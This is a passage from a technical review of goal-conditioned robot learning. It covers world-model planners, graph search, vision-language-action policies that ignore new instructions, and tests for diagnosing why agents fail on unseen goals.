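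The fault lay in the planner's cost function, which measured the distance between encoded images. Singh compared this distance with the true distance between positions. As the true distance grew, the encoded distance rose at first, levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. In 26 of the 37 failures on the far goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

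Singh then replaced only the planner's cost function, without retraining the model. Success on the far goals rose from 26% to 98% when the cost was a small network's estimate of how many steps apart two images are, and to 88% when it was the straight-line distance between positions decoded from the encoder's output. The step estimate did better even though it tracked spatial distance less accurately, because it gave a higher cost to goals on the other side of the wall.

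This remedy was less reliable with LeWorldModel's released weights. The learned cost raised success from 14% to 34%, while using the decoded positions gave 70%. That predictor was less accurate, so the learned cost had to score predicted states unlike the real ones. All these results come from one simple environment, with a single training run per model.

Other work tries to fix the same problem. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) measures distance through a graph of neighboring states, and *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains the model to estimate whether a state is reachable within a given number of steps. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) notes that replanning brings the agent closer to its goal only if a lower cost reflects real progress, so planning more often is no substitute for these fixes.

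### How far ahead to predict

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can fail even with a perfect world model and exact distances to the goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) showed this on 16 simulated robot tasks by using the simulator itself as the world model. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each outcome by the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. With a learned model, success on the farther target was 40%.

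Distance to the goal can be a misleading measure of progress because a good plan may need a detour. A gripper may have to move around an object before pushing it, which first takes the gripper farther from its final position. If the planner looks only five steps ahead, its predictions include this increase in distance but not the later decrease. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range over which the learned model could reliably distinguish good actions from random ones.

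Looking farther ahead has a cost of its own, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If every step adds an error of at most ε and the predictor magnifies existing errors by at most a factor *L*, the error after *K* steps is at most

ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*K*−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1.2, this bound is about 0.07 after five steps and 4.7 after 25. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon on four control tasks and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the planner's normal horizon of six, and planning took three to five times as long.

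In experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, planning farther ahead helped more than the added prediction error hurt. When the goal was an image of the finished task, executing a single plan without feedback succeeded 23% of the time, and replanning raised this to 30%. Predicting all the way to the goal succeeded 47% of the time. Short plans toward nearby waypoints from an expert's solution did best, at 76%, but a robot with a truly new goal has no expert solution to take waypoints from.

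### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested whether world models trained only on expert behavior can plan for other goals. In one of the four training tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The test variants include moving to a corner without touching the block and pushing the block away from the target. Each position and action is familiar from training, but many combinations are rare or absent.

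The expert data allow a shortcut much like the faulty rule. Whenever the agent is far from the block, the expert moves toward it. A model that ignored the action and always predicted a move toward the block would fit these steps perfectly but be useless for planning a move away. Nam and colleagues tested for this shortcut by changing the action while keeping the state fixed. The predictions changed less where the expert nearly always behaved the same way, which suggests that the model relied partly on the expert's habits.

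The table shows planning success for three models that work from images and one that receives exact states.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | Exact states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push block to target (training) | 85% | 85% | 74% | 93% |
| Avoid block | 27% | 85% | 11% | 100% |
| Push block away | 57% | 51% | 42% | 81% |
| Insert peg (training) | 27% | 70% | 35% | 74% |
| Extract peg | 6% | 24% | 11% | 17% |
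| Move cube (training) | 31% | 73% | 60% | 30% |
| Move gripper, not cube | 7% | 75% | 89% | 95% |

With exact states, the planner did well on variants that required only free movement but did worse on those that required contact. The model can easily reuse what it learns about free movement because a step to the left has the same effect almost everywhere, while the effect of a push depends on where the agent touches the object and how the object is turned.

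LeWorldModel's failure to avoid the block must have a different cause, since the task was easy with exact states. Nam and colleagues attribute such failures to the encoder, which receives unfamiliar images when familiar positions occur in new combinations. The Sensorimotor model has the same basic architecture but also learns to infer the action from the change between states, and its success did not fall on this variant.

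The goals were 25 steps away and the planner looked 25 steps ahead, so a short horizon can't explain these drops. However, Nam and colleagues did not train models on the variants for comparison, so the drops may reflect harder tasks, such as extracting a peg instead of inserting one. They also did not test goal-conditioned policies, so AnyGoal shows where planners fail but not whether they fail more often than policies do.

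### Planners compared with goal-conditioned policies

Sobal and colleagues made that comparison using 23 navigation datasets. In one test, an agent had to go through a door to reach another room. The good dataset included many such crossings, while every trajectory in the restricted one stayed within a single room. Both contained three million steps.

| Method | Good data | No crossings |
|---|---|---|
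| Behavior cloning | 86% | 8% |
| Contrastive learning | 89% | 15% |
| Temporal-difference learning (GCIQL) | 94% | 22% |
| Learned waypoints (HIQL) | 96% | 26% |
| Planner (PLDM) | 80% | 34% |
| Direction-following policy (HILP) | 100% | 100% |

The planner was the worst method with good data. Without crossings, it was only slightly better than HIQL, and the difference was well within the variation between training runs. HILP solved both versions without planning. It learns a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. Its policy receives a direction to move in rather than a goal, and that direction can be familiar even when the pairing of start and goal is new.

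The planner's clearest advantage came in new mazes. Sobal and colleagues trained agents on random movement in 5 to 40 small mazes, then tested them in mazes with different walls, which were visible in the images. The planner generalized best even after training on five mazes, and only its success held up as the layouts became less like those in training. HILP and the goal-conditioned policies failed. All six methods had succeeded at least 97% of the time when trained and tested in one maze, so the new layouts caused these failures. The planner's predictor applied the same small filters everywhere in the image, and this built-in symmetry may explain part of its advantage.

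A planner can also pursue goals that a goal-conditioned policy can't express. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost to make the planner flee from a pursuer. This required no retraining, and the planner fled better than HILP did.

These results did not carry over to harder tasks. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) tested three planners, including PLDM and LeWorldModel, on 13 image datasets from OGBench. All three scored zero on 12 of the datasets, while contrastive learning averaged 27.5% across all 13. The scores depend heavily on the test, since *LeFlow* (2026) reports a success rate of about 73% for LeWorldModel on a different cube benchmark.

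Part of the problem is how the planner searches for actions. Hu and Xu's system has a policy that turns random numbers into actions like those in the data. Across 30 datasets, the policy succeeded 28% of the time without any search. Searching over all possible actions lowered this to 10%, because the search found unfamiliar actions whose results were overestimated, the same weakness that made plain value learning fail in the point task. Searching over the random numbers, which kept the actions realistic, raised success to 52%. But both the policy and the value function that guides the search take the goal as an input, so Hu and Xu gave up the strict separation between goal and controller to get these gains.

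### Searching through stored states

Another way to plan is to search for a route through states the agent has already visited and give a goal-conditioned policy one nearby waypoint at a time. A policy with perfect planning invariance would not need waypoints, because it would act the same way given only the final goal. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) built a graph with a node for each stored observation and linked only observations that were close together according to the value function. It then used Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route.

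Combining several value networks reduced the risk of false shortcuts. In a simulated house with images as goals, the method reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while the success rate of policies without search fell quickly as goals got farther away.

In 22 houses not used in training, Eysenbach and colleagues' agent reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away with search, and less than 20% with the policy alone. At 20 steps, it reached 40% with search and almost none without it. But the researchers first collected 1,000 random observations in each house, so the agent had a rough map of it before the test.

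*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to policies trained offline, without retraining them. Its graph uses 4,000 states from the dataset and penalizes long hops instead of forbidding them. If hops over 24 steps count as long, four hops of 12 steps have a total weight of 48, but one hop of 48 steps has a weight of 48 million. The search therefore takes a long hop only when there is no other route.

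In OGBench's giant mazes with short training trajectories, this search raised HIQL's success from 0% to 81% with a moving point, from 1% to 79% with the ant and from 4% to 78% with the humanoid. With other thresholds, the ant's success was as low as 1%. On four manipulation tasks, search raised another policy's success by at most two percentage points. Opryshko and colleagues explain that the goals in those tasks lay outside the main body of data, with few or no stored states between the two.

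To predict this failure without running the robot, they also propose dividing the longest hop in the planned route by the estimated distance to the goal. This ratio was 0.04 to 0.22 in the mazes and 0.46 to 0.62 in manipulation. A low ratio is not enough for success, because the policy must also be reliable over short distances.

### Range and computing cost

Separating the goal from the controller widens the range of goals an agent can reach when the training data cover the effects of its actions and only the layout, the purpose or the pairing of start and goal is new. The evidence is strongest for navigation. But planning can be slow. PLDM took 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for an ordinary policy. Graph search is much faster once the graph is built. Opryshko and colleagues needed 35 to 100 seconds to build it, then usually less than a second to find a route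 and about 1.5 milliseconds per step.

*LeFlow* replaces the search over actions with a learned planner, which beat LeWorldModel's search by 6 to 27 points on four benchmarks. But a network that proposes plans for a goal normally has to take that goal as an input, which brings back the risk that it will respond badly to an unfamiliar goal.

None of these comparisons tested a planner and a goal-conditioned policy on the same held-out region of goals, like the left half of the table that Yang and colleagues held out. A planner that had only seen pushes on the right could easily calculate the distance to a target on the left from the target's coordinates. But it would still have to predict what happens when the arm touches a block there, and the world models in AnyGoal did worst at contact, even in familiar positions.

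## Large robot policies that take images or language as goals

Most of the agents described so far receive a goal as coordinates, a set of objects or an image of the finished scene. Someone using a robot at home is more likely to tell it to "put the mug on the plate". The largest current robot policies accept such instructions, and some also accept images.

### How a sentence or a picture enters the policy

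A vision-language-action policy starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web. Engineers then use behavior cloning to train it on recordings of robots, each labelled with an instruction that serves as the goal. The network predicts the next short series of movements from the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy has about five billion parameters and predicts 50 movement commands at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. Its input can include the whole task ("clean the kitchen"), the next step ("open the fridge door") and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image generator draws these pictures from the current camera view and the next step, and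 replaces them at least every four seconds. The policy then only has to find movements that lead from the current view to the drawn one.

Navigation foundation models, which learn from large collections of recorded routes, often from many kinds of robot, also accept images as goals. In the usual test, as *World-in-World* (2025) defines it, the agent receives one photograph from an unknown building and has to come within half a metre of the place it shows. If the robot already has a map made of earlier images, it can split a distant goal into a series of near ones. The policy in *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* (2026) receives the image from the next point on the map as its immediate goal, which works much like a waypoint in graph search.

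A goal can be new to these policies because an object is in an unfamiliar place, the instruction asks for something different, the task has more steps or the building is new. But it is hard to tell whether such a goal is outside the training range. Ai and colleagues say their dataset contains so many scenes and behaviors that they cannot be certain which tasks are unseen. This is easier to judge in tests on a small benchmark, because the data used for the final stage of training are known.

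### Moving the objects in a familiar test

The standard benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many policies score above 95% on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in tiny shifts of the objects' starting positions, so a policy can score well by repeating memorized movements.

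Researchers moved the target object farther from its usual place. OpenVLA, an early open policy, and π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, never succeeded when the shift exceeded 0.2 units. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded with shifts of up to about 0.4 units. The gripper tended to go to the object's old position, and when the researchers removed a bottle, the arm still reached for the spot where it had been. Policies also failed at longer tasks. One that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when a single instruction combined the two.

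*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Objects moved or added | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |

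π0 does much better with changed objects here than in LIBERO-PRO, partly because this category mixes two changes. Extra objects barely affected several policies, including π0, while moving the target lowered success sharply. Changes to the camera or the starting pose leave the goal itself alone, so those failures show that the policies are fragile in general and not that they handle new goals badly.

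Scores have since risen, and *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8% across all seven changes, 2.1 points above π0.5, after training only on the official demonstrations. Its policy succeeded 96.2% of the time when the starting pose changed, but only 60.9% when the camera changed. Moved objects also still lower the scores of some newer policies. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 21 points when the object layout changed, which the paper attributes to placements outside the training distribution.

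Good scores on reworded instructions are harder to interpret. *DIVA* (2026) explains that the rewording keeps the intended task the same, so the score of a policy that ignored the instruction entirely would not drop. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks as it had with the instruction.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

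Suppose one arrangement of groceries always appears in training with the instruction to put the soup in the basket. A policy that follows the instruction and a policy that always takes the soup in this scene both match the demonstrations perfectly, like the correct and faulty rules in the point task. Researchers distinguish them by keeping the scene the same and asking for the tomato sauce. If the arm still puts the soup in the basket, it can evidently see, grasp and place objects, but the instruction did not determine which object it chose. If it reaches for the sauce and drops it, the problem is more likely to be the grasp.

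Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, began by testing how often policies could complete tasks from the scene alone. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2% of the Object tasks and π0.5 completed 56.6%. Both completed only about 10% of the Goal tasks. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy that always performed the same task would score 10%.

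They then gave the policies new, feasible instructions in the familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the training task 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task 0.4% of the time and the training task 78.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the object used in training raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. A less cluttered scene may explain some of this gain, but the policies clearly had skills they were not using while the familiar object was present.

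*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the swap with newer policies, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action" models, which also learn to predict future images. The requested object was always visible and within reach, and in simulation it had also appeared in the training set. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the policy headed for each object and completed the corresponding task.

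| Policy | Headed for requested object | Completed requested task | Headed for old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

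When π0.5 headed for the requested object in simulation, it completed the task almost nine times out of ten, so its low score comes mainly from choosing the wrong object.

The words still had some effect. Replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success on the original Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%, but replacing only the object names with random nouns left it at 96.6%. Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the network's features for the instruction, and it identified the requested object almost perfectly. This is an easy test, because those features come from words that name the object, but it shows that training on the robot tasks had not erased the information. It is still unclear why the information so rarely controls the arm, since their analysis of the network found only correlations.

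### Teaching a policy to use the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a correction that exaggerates the effect of the instruction. At each step, the system predicts one action with the instruction and another without it, then computes

action = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the action without the instruction, *a*₁ the action with it, and ω the strength of the correction. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 4 centimetres right toward the familiar object without an instruction, and 1 centimetre right with one. With ω = 1.5, the result is 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, a small movement to the left. The best version of this method raised π0.5's success on the swapped tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. It can't supply a skill that the policy lacks, and too large an ω makes the movements inaccurate.

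A few demonstrations of the alternative tasks can help more. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task, then tested it on four other tasks, ten times each. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. Adding the correction to the version trained with two demonstrations of each raised the number of successes to 30.

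Engineers can also make the training data contradict the shortcut without collecting more recordings. *CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels, which describe other things the robot could have done in the same scene. A navigation policy trained without these labels largely ignored language and relied on general habits such as avoiding collisions. In a manipulation test with distracting objects, the labels doubled the success rate.

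Physical Intelligence used much more varied data. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to reverse a familiar cleaning task by putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data collected for that task showed only the opposite direction. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks. For the microwave task, it was essential to have pictures from an image generator, which had learned from web images and could draw the food going into the fridge. These pictures gave the policy a nearby visual goal in place of an unusual sentence. The system still has to interpret the instruction correctly, but the image generator now does much of the interpreting.

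To test the effect of data variety, Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of the data that covered the widest range of tasks and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on new short tasks, even though both had the same amount of data.

### Unseen homes and unseen tasks

π0.5 did poorly on swapped instructions, although Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents it as a policy for homes it has never encountered. A policy can work in a new kitchen and still ignore an instruction that conflicts with what it usually does in a familiar scene.

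Ai and colleagues tested both abilities together. They gave π0.7 fourteen series of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, and it followed far more of the instructions than the two older models did. Across their experiments, success was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of a task and a robot. In one such pairing, π0.7 folded shirts with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time.

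Long unseen tasks were still too hard for π0.7 to do from a one-sentence request. To get a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person had to guide it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second policy on these instructions, and it guided the robot about as well as the person had. Breaking a task into familiar steps therefore helps when goals are given as sentences, as it does when they are given as coordinates.

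Another company, Figure, tested its humanoid robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's large dataset of human behavior (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The evaluation was blind and covered 420 trials (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores in other places (腾讯科技, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*). The result is good evidence that the robots can generalize to new homes, but it doesn't show whether they can follow a new instruction.

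### Very deep networks

Deeper networks, as well as more data, can improve a goal-reaching agent. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used contrastive learning networks with up to 1,024 layers, compared with the usual two to five. The agents explored simulated walking and manipulation tasks from scratch, without demonstrations or rewards. Greater depth improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50 and produced qualitatively new behavior.

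This agrees with the gains from larger networks in the box-moving grid. But these agents practiced in the environments, so the factor of 2 to 50 measures how well they learned to reach commanded goals there, not how well they succeed in a region that training left out. The agents also did not have to interpret instructions or work in a new building.

### Navigation over longer routes

Navigation policies also do worse as the goal gets farther away. When *UrbanGround* (2026) tested models in a simulated city built at real scale, success generally fell with distance and was close to zero on routes that crossed several streets. More than half of the long attempts ended closer to the goal than they began, but an agent heading in a random direction would do so nearly half the time.

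The models also struggled to understand the goal. Success dropped substantially when they had to infer their destination from the instruction instead of being given its name, even though these routes were about as long as the short ones.

Shorter real-world routes are easier. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) tested three systems 100 times each on routes of 9 to 45 metres, mostly indoors. Its own system succeeded 60% of the time without fine-tuning on the real robot, compared with 49% and 53% for the other two. With 100 trials each, the lead over the better competitor could be due to chance.

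An agent may also interpret the goal correctly and still fail to reach it. *GG-Nav* (2026) fine-tuned a navigation foundation model to search for objects, and the model succeeded in 25.4% of 500 attempts. In 41% of the failures, the target appeared only briefly, in camera frames that the model's memory did not keep. In another 20%, the model found the target but did not stop accurately beside it.

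### Company tests and independent tests in late 2026

The most encouraging results come from companies testing their own robots, while the instruction-swap tests come mostly from university researchers. The test conditions also differed between the two groups. Physical Intelligence ran π0.7 directly after training on its full, varied dataset, while the swap tests used policies fine-tuned on small datasets in which a scene usually had one task. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's instruction features grouped mainly by requested object before this fine-tuning and, in the middle layers, mainly by scene afterward.

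Customers are likely to fine-tune the newer models too. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets companies train its latest models on their own recordings. If a factory uploads only recordings in which each workstation has one task, it recreates the conditions under which π0.5 ignored new instructions. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested π0.7, so their results don't show whether its better instruction following would persist after such training.

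## Telling missing skills from misread goals

A robot that puts the soup in the basket after someone asks for the sauce makes an informative mistake, because it shows that it can grasp and carry things. When an arm simply misses a new target, the benchmark records a failure whatever the reason. At least six causes are possible:

- The agent never learned a movement that the goal requires.
- The goal encoding, the internal vector into which the network turns the goal, is wrong.
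- The value estimate is wrong, so a bad action scores higher than a good one.
- A small error took the agent into states missing from its training data, where it made larger errors.
- No policy could reach the goal, for example because it is beyond the arm's reach.
- The agent competently pursues something other than the goal.

Several causes of failure can apply at once, and they need different remedies. For example, more pushing demonstrations of the usual kind won't help a robot arm that already pushes well but toward the wrong place.

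### An invented robot with a known fault

We invented the robot in this example and all its numbers, so we know the fault in advance and can check which tests would find it. An arm pushes a single block, red or blue, along a table. Positions run from −40 centimetres at the left edge to 40 at the right. The goal is a photograph of the block at its target. An encoder turns the photograph into a vector, and a controller uses this vector and the block's current coordinates to choose movements.

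In training, blocks start anywhere, but red blocks always go to the right half and blue blocks to the left. The encoder has learned to use the picture to determine how far from the center line a block should go, and the block's color to determine which side. This works on every training goal.

The arm's goal encoding is entangled, meaning it is accurate only on training goals because it relies on regularities found only in them. It gives a photograph of a red block at −10 the vector for +10, so if the block starts at +20, the arm pushes it to +10 and stops. The arm reaches 94% of familiar goals but only 2% of left-hand goals for red blocks.

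### Six tests and what can mislead them

The engineers could first train the same network on the full range of goals for both colors. Suppose the new policy reaches 91% of the left-hand goals for red blocks. Then the goals are reachable, and their difficulty explains only about 3 of the 92 points lost. If the new policy also failed, the goals might be unreachable or the training method too weak. The comparison doesn't show which part of the original policy is at fault. The engineers would also have to choose between using the same amount of data, which leaves fewer examples per goal, and using more.

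Another test replaces the goal with familiar waypoints. The engineers show the arm photographs of the red block at 15, 10, 5 and 1, one after another, and it pushes the block to 1 in 93% of trials. It can therefore push past the place where it stopped before. Failure would have been harder to interpret, because the waypoints might have been badly chosen. Success has two explanations as well, since waypoints help both when the distant goal has a bad encoding and when the value estimates are unreliable over long distances. Here they also can't finish the task, because every familiar waypoint for a red block is on the right. (A policy with planning invariance would gain nothing from waypoints, whatever its skills.)

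Opryshko and colleagues in effect ran this test when they gave HIQL waypoints from a graph search without retraining it. In a giant ant maze with short training trajectories, its success rose so much that it must already have been able to make the short movements. The value estimates were consistent over short distances, where violations of the triangle inequality averaged at most 3.1 steps, but the average violation over all distances was more than 570 steps. In the same maze with long training trajectories, waypoints raised HIQL's success only from 65.0% to 65.8%, so the remaining failures there need another explanation.

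The engineers can also shift the whole scene so that the same relative movement falls inside the training range. Moving everything 15 centimetres to the right turns a push from 20 to −10 into a push from 35 to 5. After the shift, the arm succeeds 92% of the time, so it can push a red block 30 centimetres to the left. Failure would have suggested that the arm had not learned the movement. The test is exact in Yang and colleagues' point task because the task has translation symmetry. With a real arm, the shift also changes the joint angles, which can make a push easier or harder.

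Shifting the scene changes both the goal and the states along the way, so success doesn't show which one caused the original failure. A second test uses a familiar goal but starts the block in the suspect region. The hypothetical arm pushes a red block from −30 to 10 without trouble, so unfamiliar states are an unlikely cause.

The engineers can test the controller directly by giving it a hand-made goal encoding. They give it the vector for a *blue* block at −10 while a red block is on the table. The arm pushes the red block to −10 in 90% of trials, so the controller works and the fault is in the encoder. Failure would have been ambiguous, because even a correct vector may be unlike anything the controller received in training. Here the engineers can take a familiar vector from the blue goals, but they would have to guess one if no block of either color had ever gone to the left half.

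Researchers could instead collect 40 demonstrations of red blocks going left and retrain either the encoder or the controller alone. Retraining the encoder raises success on these goals to 89%. Retraining the controller raises it to 45%, but cuts success on the right by about half. Retraining the controller can't solve the problem because the encoder gives photographs of a red block at −10 and at +10 the same vector, so the arm behaves the same way for both goals from the same start. If the arm had lacked a movement, retraining the controller should have helped more. The main risk with this test is that a flexible encoder learns to produce vectors that trigger the correct movements without representing the goal correctly. Using few demonstrations reduces this risk.

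Finally, the engineers can fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the target's position from the vector. A probe fitted on training goals gives about +10 for the photograph of the red block at −10. That suggests a faulty encoding, but a probe can also fail outside its own training range. If the engineers include new goals when fitting the probe, it may instead pick up information that hardly affects the behavior, as in the instruction swaps of Jiang and colleagues. A probe is therefore more convincing together with a test that changes the vector and checks whether the behavior changes too.

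### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

None of these tests can tell whether an agent chooses badly because its value estimates are wrong or because its policy makes poor use of good estimates. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separated these causes by giving the value function and the policy different amounts of data. If success rises only with the policy's data, the policy is the bottleneck. They compared three ways of extracting a policy from a value function, using eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

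The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value learning method. In a goal-conditioned ant maze with contrastive values, weighted imitation scored 37. A method that directly raises the policy's estimated value, while keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, scored 58. The second method was at least as good as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 comparisons. One reason is that weighted imitation produces only actions inside the convex hull of the recorded ones, even if the value function assigns a higher value to an action just outside it.

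Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that weighted imitation generalized best to new goals. The results are compatible because the 2024 study did not hold out a region of goals, and the plain value learning that did badly in the point task had no constraint keeping it close to the recorded actions.

To test for drift into unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues measured the policy's error, meaning how much its actions differed from an expert's, on three sets of states: those in the training data, recorded states held out from training, and those the policy reached when it acted. They then let agents from six tasks continue training by acting. In many tasks, only the error on the agent's own states fell, and this error predicted success best. The offline policies were apparently already about as good as they would get on familiar states.

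The measure requires an expert for comparison, and it can mislead when several actions are equally good. It also covers new states in general, including those on the way to familiar goals. A policy can therefore fail on a new goal because it drifted into unfamiliar states, even if it encoded the goal correctly.

A cheaper check leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts each action slightly in the direction that raises its estimated value:

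*a* ← *a* + β∇ₐ*Q*(*s*,*a*).

The last factor gives the direction in which the value rises fastest, and β sets the size of the adjustment. If success improves, the value function contained useful information that the policy was not using. If it doesn't, the values may be wrong, or the policy may already follow them well. The adjustment improved results in many of the study's eight tasks.

Park and colleagues distinguish two horizons in long tasks. The value horizon is the number of steps over which value estimates build on one another, and the policy horizon is the number of steps over which a single policy has to steer. Multi-step value learning, which shortens only the value horizon, did better on the 20-button puzzle, while cloning with learned waypoints, which shortens only the policy horizon, did better with the eight cubes. This suggests that the main obstacle was learning values in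 the puzzle and steering in the cube task, although the two methods also differ in whether they learn values at all.

### Encoding a goal by its distances

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) proposes encoding a goal as a list of the number of steps to it from each state. In a corridor of five squares, the encoding of square 4 is (3, 2, 1, 0, 1). An agent on square 2 can compare the entries for its neighbors, 3 on the left and 1 on the right, and go right because that square is closer to the goal.

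The exact list of distances from every state to the goal provably contains enough information for an optimal policy, because the agent can use the distances to choose the best action. The list also provably excludes irrelevant details of the goal. If two photographs show the same arrangement of blocks in different light, both are the same number of steps from every state, so their lists are identical. The red and blue blocks at −10 would also get the same encoding if color made no difference to the task.

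A first experiment, similar to the hand-made encoding test, used the puzzle Lights Out. The researchers calculated the exact distances from 64 random boards to the goal, gave the agent these numbers instead of the goal board, and encoded the current state the same way. The agent learned much faster and solved more puzzles, although the original board identifies the goal just as completely. However, calculating the distances already solves part of the puzzle. The improvement shows that the encoding matters, but not that the original agent had confused one goal with another.

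Park and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024 without supplying distances. They trained a cloned policy in an ant maze with positions written in two coordinate systems that can be converted into each other without loss. Errors on training and held-out data were nearly the same for both systems, but success when the policy acted was very different.

Engineers rarely know the exact distances, so the practical version trains a value function as an inner product, *V*(*s*,*g*) = ψ(*s*) · φ(*g*), and uses φ(*g*) as the goal input for a separate policy. The table shows success rates on selected OGBench tasks with exact states. Both encodings use the same policy-learning method.

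| Task | Original goal | Dual encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 35% | 60% |
| Several household objects | 46% | 72% |
| Puzzle, 16 buttons | 14% | 23% |
| Point in large maze | 52% | 46% |
| Ant with soccer ball | 47% | 31% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 34% | 41% |

The best of the other learned encodings averaged 35%. On seven tasks with images, the dual encoding was best or tied for best on five but scored zero on both puzzles.

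The study tested goals outside the training distribution by adding random noise to the test goals in three environments. Success fell less with the dual encoding than with the original goals. This is evidence of robustness to corrupted goals, but the study didn't exclude any region of goals from training. A slightly corrupted goal still requires the original behavior, whereas a target on the untrained half of a table requires a different one. The encoder φ would also have to produce a vector for a place absent from its training data, and the proofs about exact distances don't guarantee that this vector would be correct.

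### Encoding a goal with a fixed set of codes

In *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022) try to keep the controller's input familiar by splitting the goal encoding into up to 16 segments and replacing each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. If one segment stood for "red" or "green" and another for "apple" or "pear", a green apple would be a new combination of two familiar codes.

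In one small-maze experiment, agents trained on 8 or 16 goals and were then tested on four new ones. Agents that received goals as codes reached the new goals in fewer steps than agents that received them as ordinary vectors. But the encoder had trained on random walks that covered most of the maze, so it had probably encountered the test locations. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a controller can use new codes, not whether an encoder can handle new places. The two kinds of agent also received different exploration bonuses, which may explain part of the gap.

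A theorem in the same study guarantees a minimum average return on unseen goals, and this minimum is higher for an agent with codes. Without codes, it is lower by a term that measures how far the average value of the training goals in each group lies above the group's true average. This term vanishes as the number of training goals grows, which makes sense only if training and test goals come from the same distribution. The theorem therefore covers unseen goals within the training range, but not goals in an empty half of a table.

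Rounding can also make an error harder to notice. In the invented robot example, the photograph of the red block at −10 would get the same code as +10, so the controller would receive a familiar but wrong input.

### Failures with and without a diagnosis

Most published studies of failures on new goals only measured the failures, but a few changed one component at a time and narrowed down the cause.

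| Failure | Relevant experiment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL in giant mazes with short trajectories | Waypoints with the policy frozen | Diagnosed as a long-range problem, since the short movements were available |
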